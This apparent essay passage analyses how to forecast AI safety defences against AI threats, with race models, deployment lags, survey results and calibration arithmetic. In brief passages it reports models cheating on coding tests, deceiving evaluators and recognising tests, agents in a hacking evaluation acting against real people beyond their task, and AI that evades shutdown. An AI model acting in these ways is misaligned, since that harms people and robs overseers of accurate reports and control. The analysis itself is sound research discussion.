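She adds that a tenfold speed-up, which in effect gives each researcher ten days for every calendar day, is better than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. The argument shows that the 12-fold and twofold figures can both be true, but it depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

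By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work, and people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

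The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but it was not statistically significant. There may have been no speed-up, or six months of data may have been too few to show one. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly Google released them (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He gave no measurement to compare with the October report, and four releases in five weeks could reflect a change in product strategy. It seems likely that AI is speeding up research at both companies, though probably not equally.

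Forecasters had mostly expected less. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" (the computing power an older method would need to match a newer model) grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming AI systems could first beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes 8% look low, though it isn't conclusive because it covers one company and uses a different measure.

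Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Experts surveyed in late 2025 made a similar error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was five correct answers on a set of only 15 problems.

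All of this evidence is about capability research. A forecast of defensive progress depends on how much AI speeds up safety research, which in turn depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose AI lets safety researchers do everything ten times as fast, without extra computing power. Under the square-root rule, a hazard rate of 5% rises to about 16%, and the five-year chance of success rises from 22% to 55%. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the other half takes as long as before, so researchers finish projects only 1.8 times as fast and the five-year chance is 29%. A reader discussing an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa made the same point about programming. If programmers spend half their time on other tasks that nobody can skip, faster coding can at most double their output.

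### When the threat speeds up too

Suppose a defence arrives at a constant rate λ and the threat it is meant to counter arrives at a constant rate μ. If the two arrivals are independent, the defence comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ). Because the rates are constant, this probability stays the same for as long as neither has arrived.

| Invented case | Defence, per year | Threat, per year | Chance that defence comes first |
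|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Both double | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Threat doubles, defence rises 1.4-fold | 7.1% | 20% | 26% |
| Only defence doubles | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Threat halves | 5% | 5% | 50% |

If AI doubles the speed of everything, defenders are no more likely to win. AI that speeds up safety research improves their chances only if it speeds up the threat by less. Someone who doubled their forecast for alignment research because of METR's twofold estimate, but kept the same date for dangerous AI, would be far too optimistic. Slowing the threat works as well as speeding up the defence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up.

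Doubling both rates does halve the average wait (1/(λ + μ)) until the first of the two events, from 6.7 years to 3.3. Parliaments, courts and standards bodies would then have half as long to act, and most of them will not work twice as fast.

Constant rates are probably a poor assumption for AI threats. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length is not a hazard rate, but the danger is unlikely to stay flat while task length grows this fast. If a defence arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year and the threat at a constant 2.5%, the defence comes first two-thirds of the time. If the threat's rate starts at 2.5% but doubles every year, the defence's chance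 of coming first falls to 20%. Nearly half of that 20% comes from the first two years, so early work on defence is worth much more in this case.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a race of this kind, in which more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with their new abilities. The graphs are "fake" because they plot intuitions, so the essay's view of which rate is rising faster is informed opinion rather than measurement.

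The formula also treats a defence as permanent once it arrives, but existing defences can weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A forecaster who expects a safeguard to weaken should therefore ask whether it will still work when the threat comes.

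The arrivals of the defence and the threat are also not independent. If researchers need a very capable AI to solve alignment, and an AI that capable is itself the threat, the defence can't come first unless companies can use the AI safely while they do the research. More hopefully, a somewhat weaker AI might be able to do most of the safety research without being capable of causing a catastrophe. Which of these is true matters more than the exact value of λ.

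### What AI can check and what people have to judge

AI systems improve fastest at tasks that a computer can grade, and these include some safety tasks. A proof checker can confirm AI-written proofs about software. A computer can check whether an attack on a misuse filter got the forbidden answer, so AI systems can try millions of attacks to find weak points. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden aim and let AI systems compete to build a tool that finds it, because the researchers already know the right answer.

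Other questions have no known answers to check work against, so no amount of AI labour will automatically settle them. Someone has to decide whether a specification describes what people want, whether a model passed a test because it is safe or only because it recognised the test, and whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team before he moved to Anthropic, is among the optimists. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. When companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it was not obvious to him that they could keep models aligned, and several early results were bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations. But developers could see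 and measure these faults, which makes them good targets for automated research. Leike does not expect alignment to be solved without further effort, and in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* he distinguishes between a problem being solvable and already being solved.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees about the present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned, despite some issues. If companies only had to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he would expect them to manage it. He worries that the hard part comes later, with systems whose work people can't evaluate directly. Training may then reward answers that only look right, and faster research based on the same faulty grades would not help.

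Leike and Hubinger disagree more about how much can be learned from today's models than about the models themselves. Leike's optimism is more convincing for faults that show up in tests, but Hubinger's caution seems better founded for systems far beyond human ability, because nobody has yet had to align one. The AI Security Institute's leaders similarly told the prime minister in a November letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

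One reply is that checking is often easier than doing. A person who could never have found a flaw in a safety argument may understand it at once when an AI points it out, and several AI systems can criticise each other's work. This helps with honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring if the critics share a blind spot, or if a model with bad aims puts its errors where it expects the checking to be weakest. In its letter, the institute warned that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and any mistake they miss could affect the next generation of models.

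DeepMind's report shows that capability research also needs judgement, so both fields have a bottleneck. But a capability team can usually see whether its score went up, while a safety team may not know whether its method worked. The default guess should therefore probably be that AI speeds up capability research somewhat more. If AI doubles the threat rate and multiplies the defence rate by 1.5 in the starting case above, defence comes first 27% of the time instead of 33%.

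Companies can change this chance by choosing where their AI systems work. If a company gave safety enough AI labour and computing power to triple the defence rate while the threat rate doubled, the chance would be 43%. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. A separate figure for safety research would be much more useful than this total for comparing the pace of defences and threats.

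### Deployment lags and public incidents

The race formula assumes that a defence works as soon as researchers find it. If deployment takes *d* years, the threat must also not arrive during those years, so the chance that the defence is in place first becomes e^(−μ*d*) × λ/(λ + μ). With λ = 5%, μ = 10% and a two-year lag, that chance falls from 33% to 27%.

The lag also makes general acceleration harmful. If AI doubles both rates but companies and governments still take two years to adopt the defence, the chance falls from 27% to 22%. If the lag halves too, the chance stays at 27%. Halving the threat rate raises the chance to 45%, while doubling the defence rate raises it to 41%. Slowing the threat helps more because it also makes the threat less likely to arrive during the lag.

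In cybersecurity, delays in adopting defences may matter more than the research that produces them. With their cyber safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every completed run of the AI Security Institute's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He advised repairing flaws within hours instead of days, disconnecting old systems that can't be updated, and keeping tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this was new, and said that the necessary tools and standards already exist. For threats like these, a forecaster should focus more on how quickly organisations will adopt existing defences than on when someone will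 invent new ones.

Public incidents can shorten the deployment lag and increase research effort. Greenblatt thinks that the risk from misaligned AI depends strongly on how hard people try, and that it could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Suppose that a frightening but limited incident has a hazard rate of 20% a year and would double the defence rate from 5% to 10%, while the threat rate is 10% and there is no deployment lag. The chance that the defence comes first is then 14%, against 29% for the catastrophe and 57% for the incident. After an incident, the defence has an even chance of arriving before the catastrophe. Its overall chance of doing so is therefore 14% + 57% × 50%, or 43%, compared with 33% if nobody responds to incidents. If the response doubles effort but the defence rate grows only with the square root of effort, the overall chance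 is 38%.

During a test of hacking ability at the AI Security Institute in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and put several teams to work on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most testing. The incident quickly led to better containment, but some of the effort came from people diverted from other work, and the pause delayed tests of how dangerous new models are. A forecaster who counts only the new work will overestimate the response.

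Political responses can take longer. After an AI-assisted attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in late 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. He hopes to secure it through the G20 group of large economies, whose leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. He admitted that the world could not wait that long. The threat has about a 10% chance of arriving during a one-year wait if the threat rate is 10% a year, and about an 18% chance if the rate is 20%.

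## Using defence forecasts in long-range risk estimates and checking calibration

A catastrophe happens only if a threat appears and an adequate defence doesn't arrive in time, so a risk estimate multiplies the chances of the two. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI threat this century, one that would cause a catastrophe against today's defences, and a 30% chance that an adequate defence arrives in time. The risk is then 20% × 70%, or 14%. If the forecaster under-predicted defence and the 30% should have been 50%, the risk is 20% × 50%, or 10%.

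A 20-point error about defence therefore changes the risk by four points. That is worth correcting, but many disagreements about AI risk are far larger. The forecaster would have to be 93% sure of the defence to cut the estimate tenfold, from 14% to 1.4%. Small corrections matter more when a defence is already likely. For example, raising its probability from 90% to 95% halves the risk, from 2% to 1%.

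The 14% is right only under these assumptions:

- The 20% leaves out defences that do not exist yet.
- The 30% is the chance of a defence in the cases where the threat appears. Threats may appear mostly when AI progress is too fast for defenders. For example, the defence might arrive in 15% of the cases with a threat and about 34% of the cases without one. That is still 30% overall, but the risk is 20% × 85%, or 17%.
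- An adequate defence always works. If it prevents only 80% of catastrophes, the risk is 20% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 15.2%, and raising the chance of the defence to 50% lowers the risk only to 12%.
- The defence doesn't change the chance of the threat. In practice, a good safeguard may deter attackers, or it may persuade a company that it can release a more dangerous model.

### Counting the same defence twice

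The easiest mistake is to apply a defence forecast to a risk estimate that already includes one. Suppose someone publishes a risk of 20% after allowing for a 30% chance of an adequate defence. Their figure before that allowance was 20% / 0.7, or 28.6%. A reader who multiplies the published 20% by 70% gets 14%, which counts the defence twice.

The reader may also think that the author under-predicted defence and should have given it a 50% chance. Correcting the estimate then means removing the old allowance for defence, which raises the risk from 20% to 28.6%, and applying the new one, which lowers it to 14.3% (28.6% × 50%). Multiplying the published 20% by 50% would give 10%, which overstates how much the better defence helps because the old allowance is still included.

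In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. About ten percentage points of this come from unaligned AI, as *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes. Ord is unusually clear that his figures already allow for people taking the risks seriously and working hard to reduce them. If everyone carried on as before, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high, or one in three.

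Ord's 10% for AI already assumes that humanity will probably respond, so a reader who halves it for that reason counts the response twice. Ord's estimate of total risk doubles without a further response, but this may not hold for AI alone. If it does, his AI risk without that response is about 20%, and anyone who expects more or less of the response than he does should start from that figure. Ord also asks readers to take only the order of magnitude from his numbers, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, so a correction from 14% to 10% is too small to matter.

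Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by asking for risk estimates under more than one assumption about the response. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that the university ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030 under two scenarios. In one, governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and in the other they took practical, cost-effective ones. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, to include a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

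In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new measures. With modest new measures, they still put five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, above 10%, and all 24 above 5%.

Turning such answers into a single forecast also requires an estimate of how likely governments and companies are to adopt the measures. If a risk is 16% without the measures and 8% with them, and the chance of adoption is 50%, the overall risk is 12%.

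### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast may itself change how likely people are to adopt a defence. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists' warnings have led to investment and rules that make the worst outcomes less likely. The scientists worry that if their forecasts took this response into account, people would relax and do less.

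Let *p* be the risk a forecaster publishes and *f*(*p*) the true risk after people react to the forecast. A consistent forecast satisfies *p* = *f*(*p*), so publishing it doesn't make it wrong.

Suppose the risk is 30% if governments do nothing more and 5% if they act strongly. Suppose also that the chance of strong action is twice the published risk *p*, so a published risk of 10% gives a 20% chance of strong action. The true risk is then *f*(*p*) = 30% − 25% × 2*p*, or 30% − 0.5*p*.

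| Published risk | Chance that governments act | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 27.5% |
| 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 60% | 15% |

The consistent forecast is 20%. A forecaster who ignores the response and publishes 30% will seem alarmist, because the true risk falls to 15%. A forecaster who assumes the response will happen and publishes 5% makes that response much less likely.

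A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that a consistent forecast must exist if the true risk changes continuously with the published one. When the published risk is 0%, the true risk can't be lower, and when it is 100%, the true risk can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. If the true risk jumps at a threshold, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose the true risk is 5% if governments act and 30% if they don't, and they act only when the published risk is at least 15%. Any forecast below 15% then leads to a true risk of 30%, and any other forecast leads to 5%, so no forecast is correct. Such cases are probably rare, because forecasters seldom know exactly what would make a government act, so from their point of view the chance of action rises gradually.

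Even when a consistent forecast exists, a forecaster may not find it by trial and error. Suppose governments react three times as strongly as in the table, so that *f*(*p*) = 30% − 1.5*p* until action becomes certain. The consistent forecast is 12%. But if the forecaster publishes 10%, the true risk becomes 15%. If she then publishes 15%, it becomes 7.5%, and publishing 7.5% raises it to almost 19%. If she keeps correcting this way, her forecasts end up alternating between 5% and 22.5%.

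Conditional forecasts avoid the problem. For example, a forecaster might publish a risk of 30% if governments do nothing more and 5% if they act strongly. Neither number depends on how likely governments are to act, so their reaction doesn't make either wrong. The pair is more useful to a minister than a single estimate of 20%, because it shows that strong action would cut the estimated risk by 25 percentage points. It also lets the forecaster give a warning without presenting it as a prediction.

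Forecasts conditional on government action have two drawbacks. Governments will either act or not, so forecasters can score only one of the two forecasts. The difference between the forecasts also may not be the effect of the action. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce risk but might also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough for a government to pass them.

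In this invented case, AI is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. Governments pass strong rules 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is mild.

| | Risk with rules | Risk without rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 20% | 30% |
| AI is mild | 2% | 4% |
| Forecast before anyone knows which | 16.4% | 9.2% |

The rules reduce the risk in both situations, but the conditional forecast is higher with them because governments mostly pass them when AI is dangerous. Reading the bottom row as the effect of the rules would make them look harmful. To isolate the effect, the question should be how the risk would change if a government passed the rules and everything else stayed the same.

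### What LEAP's experts assume about defence

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about long-range risks, including the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's estimate under two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

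| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. So they did consider defence, at least in their written reasons. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

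The experts' figures are also compatible with defences improving over time. In the rapid scenario, the risk grows by about 0.2 points a year between 2030 and 2050, but by only 0.1 points a year between 2050 and 2100. However, experts would give similar answers if they expected no new defences but thought the most dangerous period would come early.

Nobody can calculate from these answers how much defence the experts expected. If the median expert thought rapid progress would bring a 40% risk with no response, the 10% answer implies that they expected defence to remove three-quarters of the risk, but only a sixth if they thought the risk with no response was 12%. Someone who suspects that the panel under-predicts defence therefore can't tell how large a correction to make. To find out how much defence the experts assumed, the panel would have to answer the same question again, assuming that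 nobody adds any safeguards.

### The dispute in *Roots of Disagreement*

Rosenberg and colleagues studied the role of defence more directly in April and May 2023. They asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

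The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They gave the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it did not. These are the median answers for four of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
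|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 10% | 8% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |

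The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mostly about alignment: what alignment researchers believe, whether they have a solution, and whether models have developed dangerous abilities. The sceptics cared more about questions about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

Both groups gave a 5% chance of an alignment solution, but they disagreed about how much it would matter. If both had under-predicted it and the right figure was 20%, then based on the medians in the table, the concerned group's risk would fall from about 23% to 19%, and the sceptics' would not change.

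The sceptics may still have thought defence was useful. One of their arguments was that people would probably solve the alignment problem, so some of them may have already counted on a solution. They also thought killing everyone would be very hard and 2100 was too soon. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The definition of the solution may also have put the sceptics off, because the concerned group would choose the experts who decided whether a solution counted.

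Different expectations about defence could hardly explain the whole gap between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%. If both groups agreed about the threat, and the concerned group put the chance of an adequate defence at 30%, the sceptics would have to put it at 99.6%.

The study includes a small, direct example of a participant leaving out society's response. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 21% to 18% and admitted that regulation had not really been part of their original model. Schubert calls this omission sleepwalk bias, but correcting it changed the estimate by only three points. Because the study had 22 participants, who spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, it is better evidence of how people reason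 about defence than of how much they underrate it.

### Keeping a record of defence forecasts

Forecasters should ask separate questions about AI capabilities and safeguards to avoid the confusion seen in answers to the METR question. If METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, some concerned participants would worry more because danger was closer. Others would worry less because testers had found the abilities in time and governments might respond. One participant agreed with both arguments and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out".

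A useful record has matched pairs of questions. If a forecaster predicts how long next year's misuse filter will withstand experts, she should also predict how well next year's model will do on a test of dangerous knowledge, with the same closing date. She records both forecasts in advance, keeps every question she asked, and tracks the accuracy and average signed error of each kind. If the average error is +6 points for defence and +11 for capability on comparable yes-or-no questions, her record supports the absolute claim (that defence progresses more than forecast) but not the relative one (that defence exceeds its forecasts by more than capability does).

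For questions about quantities, she can also count upside surprises, meaning outcomes that show more progress than her median forecast. If her forecasts are unbiased, these should occur half the time. This count doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because an event with a 30% chance should happen only 30% of the time.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose defence actually beats the median forecast 65% of the time. To distinguish this from 50%, a researcher would usually choose a test that wrongly finds a bias in only 5% of unbiased forecasters (the significance level) and detects the real bias 80% of the time (the power). The number of independent questions needed is approximately:

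*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square roots measure how much individual outcomes vary if the rate is 50% and if it is 65%. With 85 questions, the researcher would need to see about 52 upside surprises to conclude that forecasters were biased. Smaller biases take far more questions to detect:

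| True rate of upside surprises | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

The relative claim needs more evidence because the researcher also has to estimate the rate for capability. Telling 65% for defence from 50% for capability would take about 170 questions of each kind. The numbers also rise if outcomes are correlated. If questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 85 questions become 187.

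AI safety has one scored numerical forecast of defence with a known result, the Hypermind question about altered photographs, and progress fell short of the forecast. The two forecasts of climate technology in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also too optimistic. That makes three misses in the same direction, but even five would not be significant at the 5% level, because an unbiased forecaster has a 6% chance of missing in the same direction five times out of five. A group that resolved 20 independent defence questions a year would need more than four years to resolve 85.

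A forecaster can learn from the record before then. Suppose she starts out thinking a 50% rate and a 65% rate are equally likely, and nine of the first 12 outcomes are upside surprises. This result is 3.6 times as likely at a 65% rate as at a 50% rate, so she should now be 78% confident in the 65% rate. She could reasonably raise her next defence forecasts a little, though the same calculation would lower her confidence in the 65% rate if the next few outcomes were disappointing.

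### From two years to the end of the century

Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from short-run questions about geopolitics. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than their forecasts over two years or less. Nobody has a record of forecasts that cover most of a century.

Small errors in annual forecasts can grow over longer periods. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a defence has a 5% annual hazard rate of arriving, and the true rate is 7%. The chances of it arriving within one year are then 4.9% and 6.8%, and it would take more than 1,000 independent questions to tell them apart. Over 20 years, the chances are 63% and 75%. The forecaster could therefore look well calibrated every year and still underestimate the chance of the defence arriving by 2046 by 12 points.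 The error would be much larger if progress sped up or stopped during that time.

A forecaster who is calibrated at ordinary probabilities may not be calibrated at very low ones. Someone whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time may still say 0.1% when the right answer is 1%. It would take hundreds of resolved questions to expose this mistake, because even among 300 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 5% chance that none happens. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. He thinks the institute's own extinction figures could be too high or too low.

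Short-run results also can't settle a long-run dispute between people who made the same short-run forecasts. Both groups in *Roots of Disagreement* gave a 5% chance that experts would announce an alignment solution by 2030, so their scores on that question will not show whose view of 2100 was better. The best of the cruxes would close only about one point of a 23-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust people about 2100 if they turn out to be right about 2030. So far, short-run accuracy in the tournament has shown no correlation with long-run views.

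The relevant defences will also change. Questions that resolve in two years are mostly about filters and monitors for today's models, while a risk estimate for 2100 depends mainly on methods for controlling systems far more capable than people. If a long record showed that a forecaster's two-year defence forecasts were 12 points too low on average, she could reasonably raise the chance of a new filter from 30% to 42% and lower her estimate of misuse risk over that period from 14% to 11.6%. The same record would give her little reason to add 12 points to the chance that someone will align a superintelligent system by 2060.
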